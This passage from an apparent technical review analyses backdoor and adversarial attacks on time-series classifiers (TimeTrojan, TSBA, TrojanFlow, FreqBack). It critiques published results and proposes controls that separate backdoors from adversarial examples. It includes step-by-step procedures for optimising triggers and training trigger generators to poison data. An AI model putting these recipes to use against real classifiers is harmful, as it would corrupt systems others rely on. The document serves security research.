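Here a is the step size, and "clip" keeps each value within ε of its original value. With a = 0.1, the first step gives (0.10, 0.61, 1.51, −0.61, −1.51). After three steps PGD reaches the same point as FGSM, because the signs of the gradient never change in such a simple classifier. In a neural network the signs often change, and PGD can then change direction between steps, while FGSM may overshoot.

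The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only the most influential values. If F_j is the probability of class j, the saliency of time step t for target class k is

S_t = (∂F_k/∂x_t) · |Σ_{j≠k} ∂F_j/∂x_t|,

or zero if raising x_t would make the target class less likely. The saliencies in the example are 0.011, 0, 0.002, 0.028 and 0, so JSMA starts with the fourth value. Raising it by 0.3 lifts P to 0.35, with the other four values untouched. JSMA then recomputes the saliencies and repeats. The second value has a larger effect on the score but would have to go down, and this form of the rule only considers increases. A version for signals should consider both directions.

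### TimeTrojan

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning based Time Series Classification*, argue that most existing backdoor techniques fail on time series. They analysed what makes a backdoor effective, drew up principles for designing triggers, and then built TimeTrojan, an attack based on constrained multi-objective optimisation. The abstract does not list the principles, but the attack's design, as Xiang and colleagues describe it, suggests at least two. The trigger should be placed where the network is most sensitive, and its values should be fitted to the network.

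TimeTrojan uses a gradient-based saliency map to choose the time steps that most affect the prediction of the target class, much as JSMA does. Later research on adversarial examples offers some support for choosing positions carefully. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, searched for influential positions and estimated gradients only there. Against an LSTM on UWave, this raised the success rate from 19.3% to 27.3% and cut the share of attacks that a detector caught from 90.9% to 6.8%.

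TimeTrojan then sets the values at the chosen steps by differential evolution, a search method that needs no gradients. The standard version holds a population of candidate triggers and tries to improve each in turn. Suppose the trigger covers three time steps and the current candidate is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). The algorithm picks three other candidates at random, for example

a = (0.2, −0.1, 0.2), b = (0.3, 0.1, 0), c = (0.1, 0.2, −0.2),

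and computes a + 0.5(b − c) = (0.3, −0.15, 0.3). It mixes this with the current candidate, perhaps taking the first and third values from the new one and the second from the old, which gives (0.3, 0.1, 0.3). If the mixture scores better on the network, it replaces the current candidate. As the candidates become more alike, b − c shrinks and the search makes finer adjustments.

Differential evolution is probably useful here because it can handle hard limits and aims with no useful gradient, such as the number of time steps altered, and is less likely than PGD to settle on the first good solution it finds. Its usual advantage is that the attacker doesn't need to see inside the network, but that doesn't apply here because the saliency map already requires gradients.

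The network changes during training, so a trigger that suited the old weights may not suit the new ones. Attacks of this kind therefore alternate between searching for triggers and training the network. Ding and colleagues describe the procedure behind TimeTrojan only as an iterative learning algorithm. They tested it on six classifiers and six datasets, and reported an ASR of 100% in most cases with no effect on clean accuracy.

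### How well the triggers work

The main later evidence comes from Huang and colleagues' FreqBack experiments. FreqBack optimises a weighted sum, with one term that steers the trigger towards the frequencies that most affect the network. The table shows average attack success rates in the random-label setting. Huang and colleagues tested TimeTrojan on only three of the eight datasets because it was slow.

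| Dataset | Static noise | FGSM | JSMA | PGD | TimeTrojan | FreqBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 85.3% | 77.2% | 73.0% | 86.3% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Epilepsy | 63.3% | 43.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 89.5% | 94.2% |
| RacketSports | 71.5% | 45.3% | 82.3% | 73.8% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| UWave | 44.8% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 62.0% | not tested | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 70% | 59% | 71% | 82% | – | 96% |

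FGSM did worse than static noise on five of the eight datasets, even though it tailors each trigger to the network. The gap was largest on ElectricDevices, where static noise reached 86.4% and FGSM 33.1%. The network trains on each noise segment many times, but FGSM triggers differ from series to series, so it has to learn what they have in common. Because FGSM takes a single coarse step, its triggers may also contain little that the network can learn.

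As with static noise, the networks seem to have memorised many of the PGD triggers. PGD's ASR fell from 98.3% on the training series to 79.6% on the test series for Epilepsy, and from 92.4% to 73.8% for RacketSports. FreqBack's fell by only about three points on each dataset. Results also varied greatly between networks. On UWave, for example, PGD's ASR was 89.8% against DynamicConv and 21.6% against the LSTM.

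Huang and colleagues conclude that JSMA beats the simpler gradient attacks because it chooses its positions carefully, and they cite its lead over FGSM on Epilepsy. But PGD beat JSMA on seven of the eight datasets, including Epilepsy. PGD also ran for 20 steps and JSMA for only ten, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether choosing positions helps.

TimeTrojan's ASR was 10 to 22 points higher than PGD's on the three datasets where both ran, with similar clean accuracy. Its ASR exceeded 93% in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, and reached 100% in seven. This result is strong, though lower than the one Ding and colleagues report. The random-label setting may explain the difference, since training a network on several targets is harder than training it on one.

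Clean accuracy fell by an average of 4.0 points on Epilepsy and 8.5 on RacketSports. Most of the RacketSports loss came from the CNN, whose accuracy dropped from 82.0% to 52.5%. The other four networks lost 3.3 points on average. On Climate, the results for the individual networks give an average loss of 1.3 points, although the average that Huang and colleagues print implies a loss of 3.3.

FreqBack's lead on Epilepsy also comes from the CNN, where its ASR was 83.6% and TimeTrojan's was 56.4%. Across the other four networks, TimeTrojan averaged 97.8% and FreqBack 96.8%. The two attacks are effectively tied on those networks, since the test set has 55 series and each one accounts for 1.8 percentage points.

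These comparisons did not control for trigger size. Huang and colleagues limited FGSM and PGD to ε = 0.3, used the original settings for TimeTrojan and TSBA, and penalised the size of FreqBack's triggers instead of setting a fixed bound. Some of the differences in ASR may therefore reflect larger triggers. FGSM, PGD and JSMA can also fool unpoisoned networks, so a high ASR doesn't prove that training planted a backdoor.

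### The cost of searching

Huang and colleagues timed how long three attacks took to generate triggers for a whole training set, using BiRNN as the victim. The last column gives TimeTrojan's average time per series.

| Dataset | Time steps | Training series | TSBA | FreqBack | TimeTrojan | TimeTrojan, per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RacketSports | 30 | 242 | 19.4 s | 3.5 s | 7,691 s | 32 s |
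| Epilepsy | 206 | 220 | 13.2 s | 12.2 s | 44,233 s | 201 s |
| UWave | 315 | 352 | 28.2 s | 18.9 s | 123,028 s | 350 s |

TimeTrojan took just over two hours on RacketSports and 34 hours on UWave. Evolutionary search is slow because it has to run the network on every candidate, whereas a single gradient computation gives the direction in which to adjust every value. Longer series slow the search further because each run of a recurrent network such as BiRNN takes longer, and there may be more trigger values to find, which requires more candidates.

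The timings suggest that slower classifier runs add more time on longer series than extra candidates do. TimeTrojan needed close to one second per series per time step on all three datasets. If longer series had also required many more candidates, the time would have grown faster than the length. At one second per time step, generating triggers for the 8,926 training series of ElectricDevices would take about ten days. The time might rise less steeply with length for a convolutional network, which processes the time steps in parallel.

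Huang and colleagues report that FreqBack is about 3,000 times as fast as TimeTrojan (2,200 to 6,500 times in the table), but part of this gap is due to the implementation. They ran TimeTrojan on one series at a time and attribute much of its slowness to processor bottlenecks, whereas FreqBack can test many series in parallel on a graphics card. In principle, an evolutionary search could also evaluate many candidates and series in parallel.

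The comparison is not independent either, because three of FreqBack's five authors, Yuanmin Huang, Mi Zhang and Min Yang, also worked on TimeTrojan. They probably knew how to run TimeTrojan properly, so they are less likely to have slowed it down by accident. But they were presenting a faster replacement and had little reason to speed up the old attack. Dong and colleagues, a separate group, also call earlier attacks on time-series classifiers impractical because of the computation they need during both training and use, but give no timings.

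For an attacker who controls training, 34 hours of computing is a minor obstacle. The time per series is a bigger one, because a sample-specific attack has to repeat the search for every new input. The search takes almost six minutes for one UWave gesture, which is too slow for tampering with a live signal, though not with a stored recording. A single trigger optimised in advance would avoid the delay, but a defender could search for it like any other fixed trigger. *TimeGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for forecasting models, tests it against a version of FreqBack adapted to learn one trigger and use it everywhere.

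## Networks that generate a different trigger for each series

TimeTrojan is slow because it starts a new search for every series. An attacker can avoid this by training a second neural network, called a trigger generator, that takes a series and outputs a trigger for it. Training the generator takes time, but it then produces each trigger in a single pass.

### From images to network traffic

Trigger generators come from research on images. In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to turn random numbers into a small patch, which the attacker pastes into a picture. They trained this generator together with the classifier, so that each adapted to the other. In a conditional version, c-BaN, the generator also takes the target class as input, so one generator can make triggers for every class. Both versions had success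 rates near 100% on three image datasets with almost no loss of accuracy. But patches of random noise worked equally well, so the attack did not need a generator on images.

These patches vary from one picture to the next, but they don't depend on the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, gave the generator the picture as input. To make each trigger work only on its own picture, they added some triggers to the wrong pictures during training and labelled the results with the pictures' true classes. To classify these examples correctly, the classifier has to learn whether a trigger was made for the picture it appears on.

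In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) used a network already trained to hide messages inside images (steganography). It hides a short text representing the target class as faint noise that differs from image to image. They call an attack sample-specific if no two inputs get the same trigger. This requirement is weak, because triggers that differ only in the last decimal place would meet it. So would most of the power-line noise that Jiang and colleagues used as a baseline, since they scaled it to the range of each series. Nguyen and Tran's training is stricter because it makes the differences between triggers matter to the classifier.

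*LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) replaced hand-written rules for inserting a trigger with a learned function, called the generator. LIRA first trains the generator and classifier together, then freezes the generator and trains the classifier alone, according to the *attack.LIRA* documentation page of BackdoorBench, a public collection of attack code. Doan and colleagues report 100% success on several image datasets.

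In *TrojanFlow*, Ning, Xin and Wu (2022) attacked classifiers that identify which application, such as Netflix or Skype, produced encrypted network traffic. Each input is a time series of 256 packet sizes, which restricts the trigger. Sizes must be whole numbers of bytes, up to 1,514, and the attacker can pad a packet with dummy bytes but can't shorten it without losing data. The victim may also start recording at any point, which could cut off part of the trigger.

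TrojanFlow's generator takes the sizes of the current 256 packets and the 256 before them. The attacker rounds its output to whole numbers and replaces negative values with zero. For each batch of data, the attacker first trains the classifier on random slices of clean and triggered traffic, then adjusts the generator to minimise

ℓ(triggered traffic, target class) + λ · ‖m‖,

where m is the trigger, ‖m‖ is its L2 norm and λ sets the price of size. The L2 norm favours many small changes over a few large ones. Padding one packet by ten bytes gives a sum of squares of 100, while padding ten packets by one byte each gives only 10. The trigger therefore spreads over the whole flow, and slicing can't remove it.

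In the example that Ning and colleagues plot, no packet grows by more than one byte. Traffic increased by 0.02% on average, and the ASR was 99.6% for a convolutional network and 99.8% for a recurrent one. A fixed sine wave reached 62.1% and 55.5% while adding 40.6% to the traffic. A fixed spike reached only about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten applications. However, the spike covered the last 16 packets of the flow, so random slicing often removed it.

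Ning and colleagues also tested the attacks on a second task, identifying VPN traffic. All six success rates for classifiers that read packet sizes match those from the first task to a tenth of a point. This looks like a copying error, so the second task adds little evidence. It is also unclear how far the results apply to sensor signals. Many packets in ordinary traffic share a few exact sizes, so a one-byte change may be easier for a neural network to detect than an equally small change in a noisy measurement.

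### How TSBA trains its generator

In TSBA, Jiang and colleagues use a generator on ordinary time series such as heartbeats and gestures. For a series with one channel, the generator has four layers:

- a convolution with 128 filters, each 15 time steps long, which responds to short local shapes
- a convolution with 512 filters, each 21 steps long, which combines those responses
- a dense layer with 256 units, which processes the combined responses further
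- a dense layer with one output per time step, passed through the tanh function, which keeps every value between −1 and 1

The output has the same size as the series, so the attacker can add the two value by value. Tanh lets the trigger raise some values and lower others.

Judging by the layers' output sizes, the dense layers treat each time step separately. If so, each trigger value depends on 35 values of the series, the current one and the 17 on either side. That is a quarter of an ECG5000 heartbeat but only 3% of a series in Haptics, a motion dataset with 1,092 time steps. The generator thus works like a learned filter that outputs the same trigger value wherever the same 35 values occur, except near the ends of the series.

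The attacker trains the generator and classifier as follows:

1. Train the classifier on clean data for 20 epochs (passes through the training set).
2. Pick 10% of the training series at random to receive triggers.
3. Keep the classifier fixed, and adjust the generator so that the classifier assigns the picked series, with their triggers, to the target class.
4. Generate new triggers for these series with the updated generator, and label the triggered copies as the target class.
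5. Keep the generator fixed, and train the classifier on all the clean series plus the triggered copies.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for up to 500 epochs, and stop early if the results on validation data have peaked.

Training on clean data comes first because the generator learns from gradients passed back through the classifier. A classifier with random weights has not yet learned to recognize the target class, so its gradients would not guide the generator toward that class.

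In step 3, the attacker computes how the loss changes with each trigger value. FGSM and PGD use the same gradient to alter one series directly. TSBA instead uses it to alter the generator's weights, so that what the generator learns on one series carries over to others. If g_φ is the generator with weights φ, f_θ the classifier and k the target class, step 3 reduces

ℓ(f_θ(x + clip(g_φ(x))), k)

by changing φ, and step 5 reduces the same loss, together with the loss on clean series, by changing θ.

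Clipping enforces the amplitude bound, which is 0.33 for a series that runs from −1.63 to 1.63. For example, it turns a generator output of (0.50, −0.10, 0.20, −0.90) into (0.33, −0.10, 0.20, −0.33). TrojanFlow penalizes every increase in the trigger's size, whereas TSBA does not reward its generator for staying below the limit.

Refreshing the triggers in step 4 keeps the two networks synchronised. It also trains the classifier on many versions of each trigger, which should make any one version harder to memorise. Jiang and colleagues chose joint training because their fixed patterns had worked poorly.

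On the smallest datasets, the generator has very few examples to learn from. On BirdChicken it learns from only two series, though it has about 1.5 million weights by the layer sizes above. The series are chosen at random, so some already belong to the target class. On a dataset with two equal classes, half of the chosen series do on average, so only about 5% of the training series get a triggered copy with a wrong label.

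### Why TSBA is not a generative adversarial network

The published TSBA algorithm doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' claim, repeated by Xiang and colleagues, that TSBA uses generative adversarial networks to make triggered series as realistic as real ones.

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks with opposite aims. A generator G turns random numbers z into artificial examples, and a discriminator D estimates the probability that an example is real. They play the game

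min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E is the average over examples. The discriminator improves by telling real from artificial, and the generator improves by fooling it. This contest is what makes the artificial examples realistic.

TSBA has no discriminator, and no part of its loss measures realism. Both of its networks are trained to lower the classifier's loss on triggered series, so neither is trained against the other. Salem and colleagues, who use a similar scheme, say they were inspired by generative adversarial networks but trained the generator with the target model in place of the discriminator.

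If anything, joint training with the classifier favours less realistic triggers. The classifier has to assign a clean series to its true class and the triggered copy to the target class, and both losses can be lower when the trigger makes the copy easier to tell apart from the original.

Any resemblance to real data must therefore come from clipping, which keeps each value near its original, and from the network's structure. The structure may encourage smooth triggers, because neighbouring trigger values depend on windows that share 34 of their 35 values. Where the signal changes gradually, the trigger will often do so too. But a network can respond sharply to small changes in its input, and the loss doesn't penalise jagged triggers. Jiang and colleagues describe the triggers in their plots as smooth and natural, but training doesn't ensure this.

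An attacker could add a real discriminator d, which estimates the probability that a series is untouched, and have the generator minimise

ℓ(f_θ(x′), k) − μ log d(x′),

where x′ is the triggered series and μ sets the weight of realism. Salem and colleagues suggest adding a discriminator of this kind to evade particular defences. The two terms would conflict, however. If triggered series were truly indistinguishable from clean series of their original class, the classifier would have to give both the same label. They could be perfectly realistic and still succeed only by looking like real members of the target class, which a small trigger usually can't achieve.

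### When the victim trains the classifier

Jiang and colleagues tested TSBA on 13 datasets, each with three classifiers: a TCN, a ResNet (another convolutional network) and an LSTM. In TSBA-A the attacker trains the classifier, while in TSBA-B the victim trains a new one on data the attacker has poisoned with the trained generator. The table shows the average ASR for the three classifiers on seven of the datasets, with power-line noise for comparison.

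| Dataset | Classes | Training series | Power-line noise | TSBA-A | TSBA-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KickvsPunch | 2 | 16 | 75.3% | 97.7% | 76.1% |
| BirdChicken | 2 | 20 | 77.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| ShapeletSim | 2 | 20 | 77.8% | 99.7% | 84.8% |
| UWave | 8 | 200 | 66.5% | 97.8% | 72.9% |
| ECG5000 | 5 | 500 | 75.6% | 99.8% | 86.4% |
| ArabicDigits | 10 | 6,600 | 66.3% | 96.3% | 77.1% |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 8,926 | 74.6% | 99.7% | 82.0% |
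| Average of all 13 | | | 74.0% | 99.0% | 81.6% |

TSBA-A had an ASR of 100% in 19 of the 39 combinations of dataset and classifier. In the other 20, it averaged about 98%, with a low of 94.5%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 2.45 percentage points on the single-channel datasets and 2.25 on the multichannel ones. Jiang and colleagues stopped training when the ASR and clean accuracy were best on validation data. If they reported results on the same data, these figures may make the attack look slightly better than it is.

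With TSBA-B, the ASR was 17 points lower, and the loss of clean accuracy doubled to about five points. TSBA's advantage over power-line noise also shrank, from 25 points to less than eight. Jiang and colleagues write that TSBA-B beat the noise in every experiment, but on KickvsPunch it was slightly behind with two of the three classifiers. That dataset is a poor test, though, since the clean networks scored only 51% to 54% on its two classes.

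The drop in ASR wasn't smaller on large datasets. It was about 18 points on ElectricDevices, with almost 900 poisoned series, and 19 on ArabicDigits, with 660, but less than seven on BirdChicken, with about two. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drop, that the victim's network has too few examples of the triggers because a poisoned dataset contains only one version of each, while TSBA-A refreshes them throughout training.

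A better explanation is that the generator and classifier in TSBA-A adapt to each other. The generator learns which changes work on one set of weights, and the attacker then tests the triggers on those same weights. The victim's network starts from different random weights and may learn to rely on other features, so some of what the generator learned would no longer apply. This mismatch would affect large and small datasets alike.

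Jiang and colleagues suggest that TSBA-B lowers clean accuracy more than TSBA-A because the attacker doesn't control training and because the training set lacks the clean originals of the poisoned series. The missing originals could also affect the ASR. In TSBA-A, the classifier trains on both a series and its triggered copy, which have different labels unless the series already belonged to the target class. It can fit both only by detecting the trigger. Without the original, it can fit the wrong label by memorising the series, and will then tend to misclassify clean series that resemble it. Adding the originals to the poisoned dataset would show how much their absence matters, but would also make the poisoning easier to spot.

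### One generator for every dataset

A TSBA generator normally suits a single dataset. Jiang and colleagues also trained a universal generator on ten other single-channel datasets from the UCR archive, then used it to poison each of the 13 test datasets without retraining. The universal generator has an extra convolution with 1,024 filters, each eight steps long. For multichannel data, the attacker applies it to one channel at a time.

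To train the generator, they merged the ten datasets and renumbered their classes. In each round, they drew a random sample of series and a random target class, then trained the generator with the TSBA procedure. The generator therefore had to work on many kinds of signal and for many target classes.

When the victim trained the classifier, the universal generator had an average ASR of about 80%, 1.5 points below the generators made for each dataset. The largest drop was four points, and the ASR rose in six of the 39 combinations. Clean accuracy was about two points higher on average. An attacker who can only contribute data therefore gains little by training a generator on the victim's dataset. With the universal generator, the attacker also doesn't need to know which network the victim will use.

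This result supports the idea that the two networks in TSBA-A adapt to each other. If what a generator learned about a dataset were still useful with a new classifier, training it on the right dataset should give it a large advantage, but almost none of that advantage remained. The generator probably keeps only a general ability to make changes that a new network can learn to detect. The universal generator's training favours this ability because the target class keeps changing and the generator receives only the series, so it can't specialise in pushing series towards one class.

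### The 2025 retest

Huang and colleagues reran TSBA on eight datasets with five classifiers, using 50% triggered data. The results differed greatly between the single-label setting, which Jiang and colleagues had also used, and the random-label setting.

| Dataset | Classes | ASR, single-label | ASR, random-label | Highest expected ASR if the generator doesn't know the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
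| Eye | 2 | 90.3% | 78.5% | 100% |
| Synthetic | 3 | 99.5% | 41.8% | 50% |
| Climate | 3 | 100% | 46.3% | 50% |
| Stock | 3 | 89.6% | 34.5% | 50% |
| Epilepsy | 4 | 92.9% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| RacketSports | 4 | 95.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| ElectricDevices | 7 | 98.6% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| UWave | 8 | 99.0% | 11.8% | 14.3% |

The single-label results confirm that TSBA works when the attacker controls training. The two papers have two datasets and two types of classifier in common, and their figures are close. On ElectricDevices, Jiang and colleagues report an ASR of 100% for the TCN and 99.4% for the LSTM, and Huang and colleagues report 98.3% and 99.3%. Clean accuracy fell by about two points in all four cases.

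Other classifiers lost more clean accuracy. The CNN's fell from 60.5% to 29.2% on ElectricDevices and from 75.0% to 48.9% on UWave. Over all eight datasets, the average loss was 5.6 points, more than twice what Jiang and colleagues found. The higher share of triggered data may partly explain the larger loss, but FreqBack reduced clean accuracy by only about half a point under the same conditions. FreqBack's average ASR was also higher, at 99% compared with 96% for TSBA.

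The random-label test asks TSBA's generator to do something it was not built for. Take a UWave series that shows gesture 3. The attacker may want the classifier to output gesture 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, but the generator receives only the series. It outputs the same trigger whichever gesture the attacker wants, and the classifier then gives the same answer. That answer can match a randomly drawn target only one time in seven. With C classes, the expected ASR on new series therefore can't exceed

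1/(C − 1),

however well the attacker trains the networks. The last column of the table shows this limit, and all eight averages fall below it. A few individual networks exceed it by up to five points, which is within the range of luck for such small test sets.

The limit also explains the Eye result. With two classes, only one class is wrong, so a generator that can recognise the true class can determine the target. With more classes, the training data is contradictory because similar series with similar triggers carry different labels. These contradictions probably also harmed the classifiers, whose clean accuracy on UWave fell from 78.6% to 65.0%.

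Huang and colleagues recognise part of the problem when they attribute the low random-label results to the generator's limited knowledge of the target label. Earlier in the paper, however, they blame the same results on a frequency mismatch, as they do for static noise. Their example is BiRNN, which responds most to slower changes than those TSBA mostly adds. But TSBA's average ASR against BiRNN was 95% with a single target class. A frequency mismatch may make the attack less efficient, but it can't explain why the ASR collapses when the target varies.

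The comparison with other attacks in this setting is therefore unfair to TSBA. FGSM, PGD, JSMA and FreqBack compute the trigger from the loss towards a chosen class, so each trigger depends on the target class for that series. An attacker could also give TSBA the target class, either by training one generator per class or by adding the target as an input, as c-BaN does. Salem and colleagues achieved near-perfect results with up to ten image classes, which suggests that this is feasible, though series offer less room for distinct triggers than images do.

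Neither paper tests whether a trigger works only on the series it was made for. Jiang and colleagues argue that a defender who finds some triggers still can't remove the others without the generator. This assumes that the triggers have little in common, but TSBA's training doesn't require them to differ. Salem and colleagues found that the patches from their first generator looked very similar on handwritten digits, and explained that nothing in the loss required them to differ. TSBA's triggers vary with the signal, but they could still share a component that a defender could search for. Adding one series' trigger to a different series, as Nguyen and Tran did with images, would show whether they do.

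### Newer generators

Of the seven attacks on time-series classifiers that Xiang and colleagues list, only TSBA and TrojanFlow train a trigger generator. The two most recent, TrojanTime and FreqBack, do not. The 2026 paper *TimeGuard* cites only TimeTrojan, TSBA and FreqBack as attacks on classifiers of complete series. Generators have also spread to attacks on forecasting models. BackTime, the default attack in *TimeGuard*, makes triggers with a graph neural network that models how the channels of a series influence one another.

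*CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) describes an attack that poisons synthetic data the victim wants for training an activity classifier, whereas TSBA adds a trigger to a real recording. A diffusion model, which creates realistic data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, generates artificial motion-sensor recordings. Text guides the generation through CLIP, a method for matching text with other kinds of data. The attacker can tamper with part of the diffusion model's training data or alter the guiding text. To use such a backdoor on a real person's movements, the attacker would still need a trigger that can be added to a real signal.

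No one seems to have tried variational autoencoders on time-series classifiers, though Li and colleagues suggested them as another way to make sample-specific triggers for images. No one appears to have published a trigger generator for time-series classifiers that takes the target class as an input either, even though c-BaN did this for images in 2020 and the random-label results show why it is needed.

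## Is a trigger made for one series a backdoor or an adversarial example?

A sample-specific trigger can succeed because the classifier learned to respond to it during training, or because it acts as an adversarial example and exploits a weakness the classifier would have had without poisoning. The attack success rate (ASR) includes both cases.

The five-value example used earlier to explain FGSM illustrates the second case. FGSM raised the probability of the target class to 0.48 with a bound of 0.3. If the bound is 0.35, the same step raises it to 0.51, and the unpoisoned classifier outputs the target class.

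### Where the two get mixed

The problem is clearest in FreqBack. Once the network is trained, Huang and colleagues attack the test series as follows:

1. Measure how much the network's loss rises when each frequency is disturbed, using the test series and their true labels.
2. For each test series, adjust a trigger step by step to lower the network's loss towards the wanted class, with penalties for a large trigger and for a poor match to the sensitive frequencies.
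3. Add the trigger, and count a success if the network outputs the wanted class.

The second step is a targeted adversarial attack with two extra penalties, and it would run unchanged on an unpoisoned network. (The printed algorithm uses the symbol for the original network in the loss, but the text describes triggers made against the current one.) Removing the frequency penalty lowered FreqBack's average ASR over seven datasets only from 95.3% to 94.7%.

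The same question applies to FGSM, PGD and JSMA, because they also compute each trigger from the network's gradients. It applies to TSBA to some extent, because TSBA's generator first learns against a classifier trained only on clean data. That classifier has no backdoor yet, so at that stage the generator can only learn adversarial perturbations.

Training on such triggers still changes the network. A common defence against adversarial examples is to train on perturbed series with their true labels, so that the network learns to ignore the perturbation. Poisoning uses the target label instead, and the network learns to predict that label when the perturbation is present. An attack can therefore strengthen an existing weakness, so it is useful to measure how much of the ASR the poisoning added.

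### How easy it is to fool an unpoisoned classifier

Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, attacked unpoisoned ResNets on 85 UCR datasets. FGSM cut accuracy by an average of 43.2%, and a version with many small steps cut it by 56.89%. Both attacks used a perturbation bound of 0.1, a third of the one Huang and colleagues allowed FGSM and PGD. These drops include every misclassification, though, and steering a series to one chosen class is harder when there are more than two classes. Very short series were also harder to attack.

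A generator network can do this too. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) used one against unpoisoned classifiers and found them vulnerable on all 42 UCR datasets tested. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) trained generators much as TSBA trains its own, using gradients from a frozen, unpoisoned classifier. On three two-class datasets, the best generators changed 18.5% to 97.3% of predictions in a single pass.

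Their results also vary too much to assume a typical figure for clean networks. Ten-step FGSM changed 11.3% of an LSTM's predictions on PowerCons, a dataset of electricity use, but 98.9% of a convolutional network's on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements.

Even a single pattern that works on almost every input is not necessarily a backdoor trigger. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found small fixed perturbations that made unpoisoned image classifiers misclassify most natural images. The perturbations also transferred well to other networks.

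### Controls that would separate them

Four controls would help:

- Run the same triggers on a clean network, meaning one with the same design that has never seen poisoned data.
- Repeat the whole search for triggers on the clean network.
- Retrain the victim on the poisoned data from new random weights, or with another architecture, and test the old triggers on it.
- Freeze the generator before the victim trains, so that it can't adapt to the victim's weights.

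Testing the same triggers on a clean network can give a very different answer from optimising new ones for that network. Suppose an attacker optimises a trigger for each of 100 test series against a poisoned network, and 90 succeed. Only 15 of these triggers succeed on a clean network. That low figure may have nothing to do with a backdoor, because adversarial examples often work less well on a network they weren't made for. The attacker then repeats the search on the clean network, and 60 of the new triggers succeed. The poisoning has raised the attack success rate by 30 points, from 60% to 90%.

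The triggers for between 50 and 60 series must have succeeded on both networks, so between 30 and 40 succeeded only on the poisoned one. Recording the outcome for each series would give the exact number.

Even this increase might not come from a learned trigger, since training on wrong labels could make a network easier to fool in general. If all the poisoned series share one target class, the researcher can check by searching for triggers that push series towards a different class. A similar increase for that class would suggest that the network is easier to fool in general.

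The first control is enough for a fixed trigger or a frozen generator, because the trigger doesn't depend on the network under test. The table shows which controls the main papers report.

| Attack | ASR on a clean network | New victim trained on poisoned data | Trigger or generator fixed before the victim trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA-A | no | no | no |
| TSBA-B and the universal generator | no | yes | yes |
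| FreqBack, FGSM, PGD and JSMA | no | no | no |
| TrojanTime | no | no | yes |

The missing first column matters even for fixed triggers. With power-line noise as the trigger on the Earthquakes dataset, Dong and colleagues report an ASR of 91% to 97% for MACNN, whose clean accuracy was 74.1% before and after the attack. A classifier that always outputs the target class would have almost the same accuracy on this dataset, so MACNN may have assigned most of the triggered series to that class even before the attack.

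### What the controls found on images

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, measured attack success rate (ASR) on clean and poisoned image classifiers. They computed PGD triggers against one clean network, poisoned 1% of the training images and trained a new network on the result. They compared this poisoned network with a second clean network, which they had not used to compute the triggers. All triggered images in this test had the same target class.

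| Trigger | ASR on the clean network | ASR on the poisoned network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 74.82% | 99.91% |
| BadNets patch | 0.52% | 99.87% |
| Marksman | 0.63% | 32.77% |

Poisoning accounts for almost all of the patch's success but only about 25 points of the PGD trigger's, although the two look equally effective on the poisoned network. Marksman trains a generator alongside a classifier, as TSBA does, and its triggers barely affected the clean network, so joint training doesn't have to produce adversarial examples.

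In another test, Huang, Li and colleagues used PGD triggers from four networks, which had an average ASR of 55% on a clean classifier and 90% on a poisoned one. They also varied the victim's architecture, and the ASR stayed between 87% and 99% in all 16 combinations of trigger source and victim. Poisoning therefore has a real effect for PGD triggers on images, but the triggers achieved much of their ASR without it.

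The proportions may differ for time series. Each small colour photograph in the first test has 3,072 values that an adversarial attack can change, far more than a 140-step heartbeat has.

### What the time-series results suggest

Huang and colleagues compare ASR on training and test series and interpret FreqBack's small gap as a sign that the network learned features that generalise.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy, training | Clean accuracy, test | ASR, training | ASR, test |
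|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | PGD | 100% | 89.1% | 98.3% | 79.6% |
| Epilepsy | FreqBack | 99.6% | 93.5% | 97.4% | 94.2% |
| RacketSports | PGD | 98.1% | 75.4% | 92.4% | 73.8% |
| RacketSports | FreqBack | 98.3% | 81.6% | 96.4% | 93.1% |

PGD's large gap is evidence that poisoning had some effect. There is no obvious reason for an adversarial attack on a trained network to work better on its training series, and it may even work worse, because the network is usually more confident about them. Memorised triggers would explain the gap, even if the network had not learned a backdoor that works on new series.

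FreqBack's attack success rate is only slightly lower on test series than on training series. On RacketSports it drops by about three points, while clean accuracy drops by almost 17. Either the backdoor generalises well because the trigger is much easier to learn than the sports movements, or the network doesn't need to generalise because the attacker optimises a new trigger against it for each test series.

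Huang and colleagues also applied fine-pruning, a defence that removes some of a network's weights or neurons and then trains it further, after each attack. Over seven datasets in the random-label setting, the average ASR of static noise fell from 68% to 40%, not far above the 30% expected from guessing. FGSM fell only from 62% to 51%, and FreqBack from 95% to 71%. Static noise was not fitted to any network, so its success depends on what the network learned in training. We would expect the smaller drops for FGSM and FreqBack if part of their success never depended on a backdoor.

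However, PGD's ASR fell from 83% to 57%, almost as large a drop as for static noise, so the pattern is not clear-cut. It is also unclear whether Huang and colleagues recomputed the triggers after the defence. If they did, a high remaining ASR would be weak evidence that a backdoor had survived.

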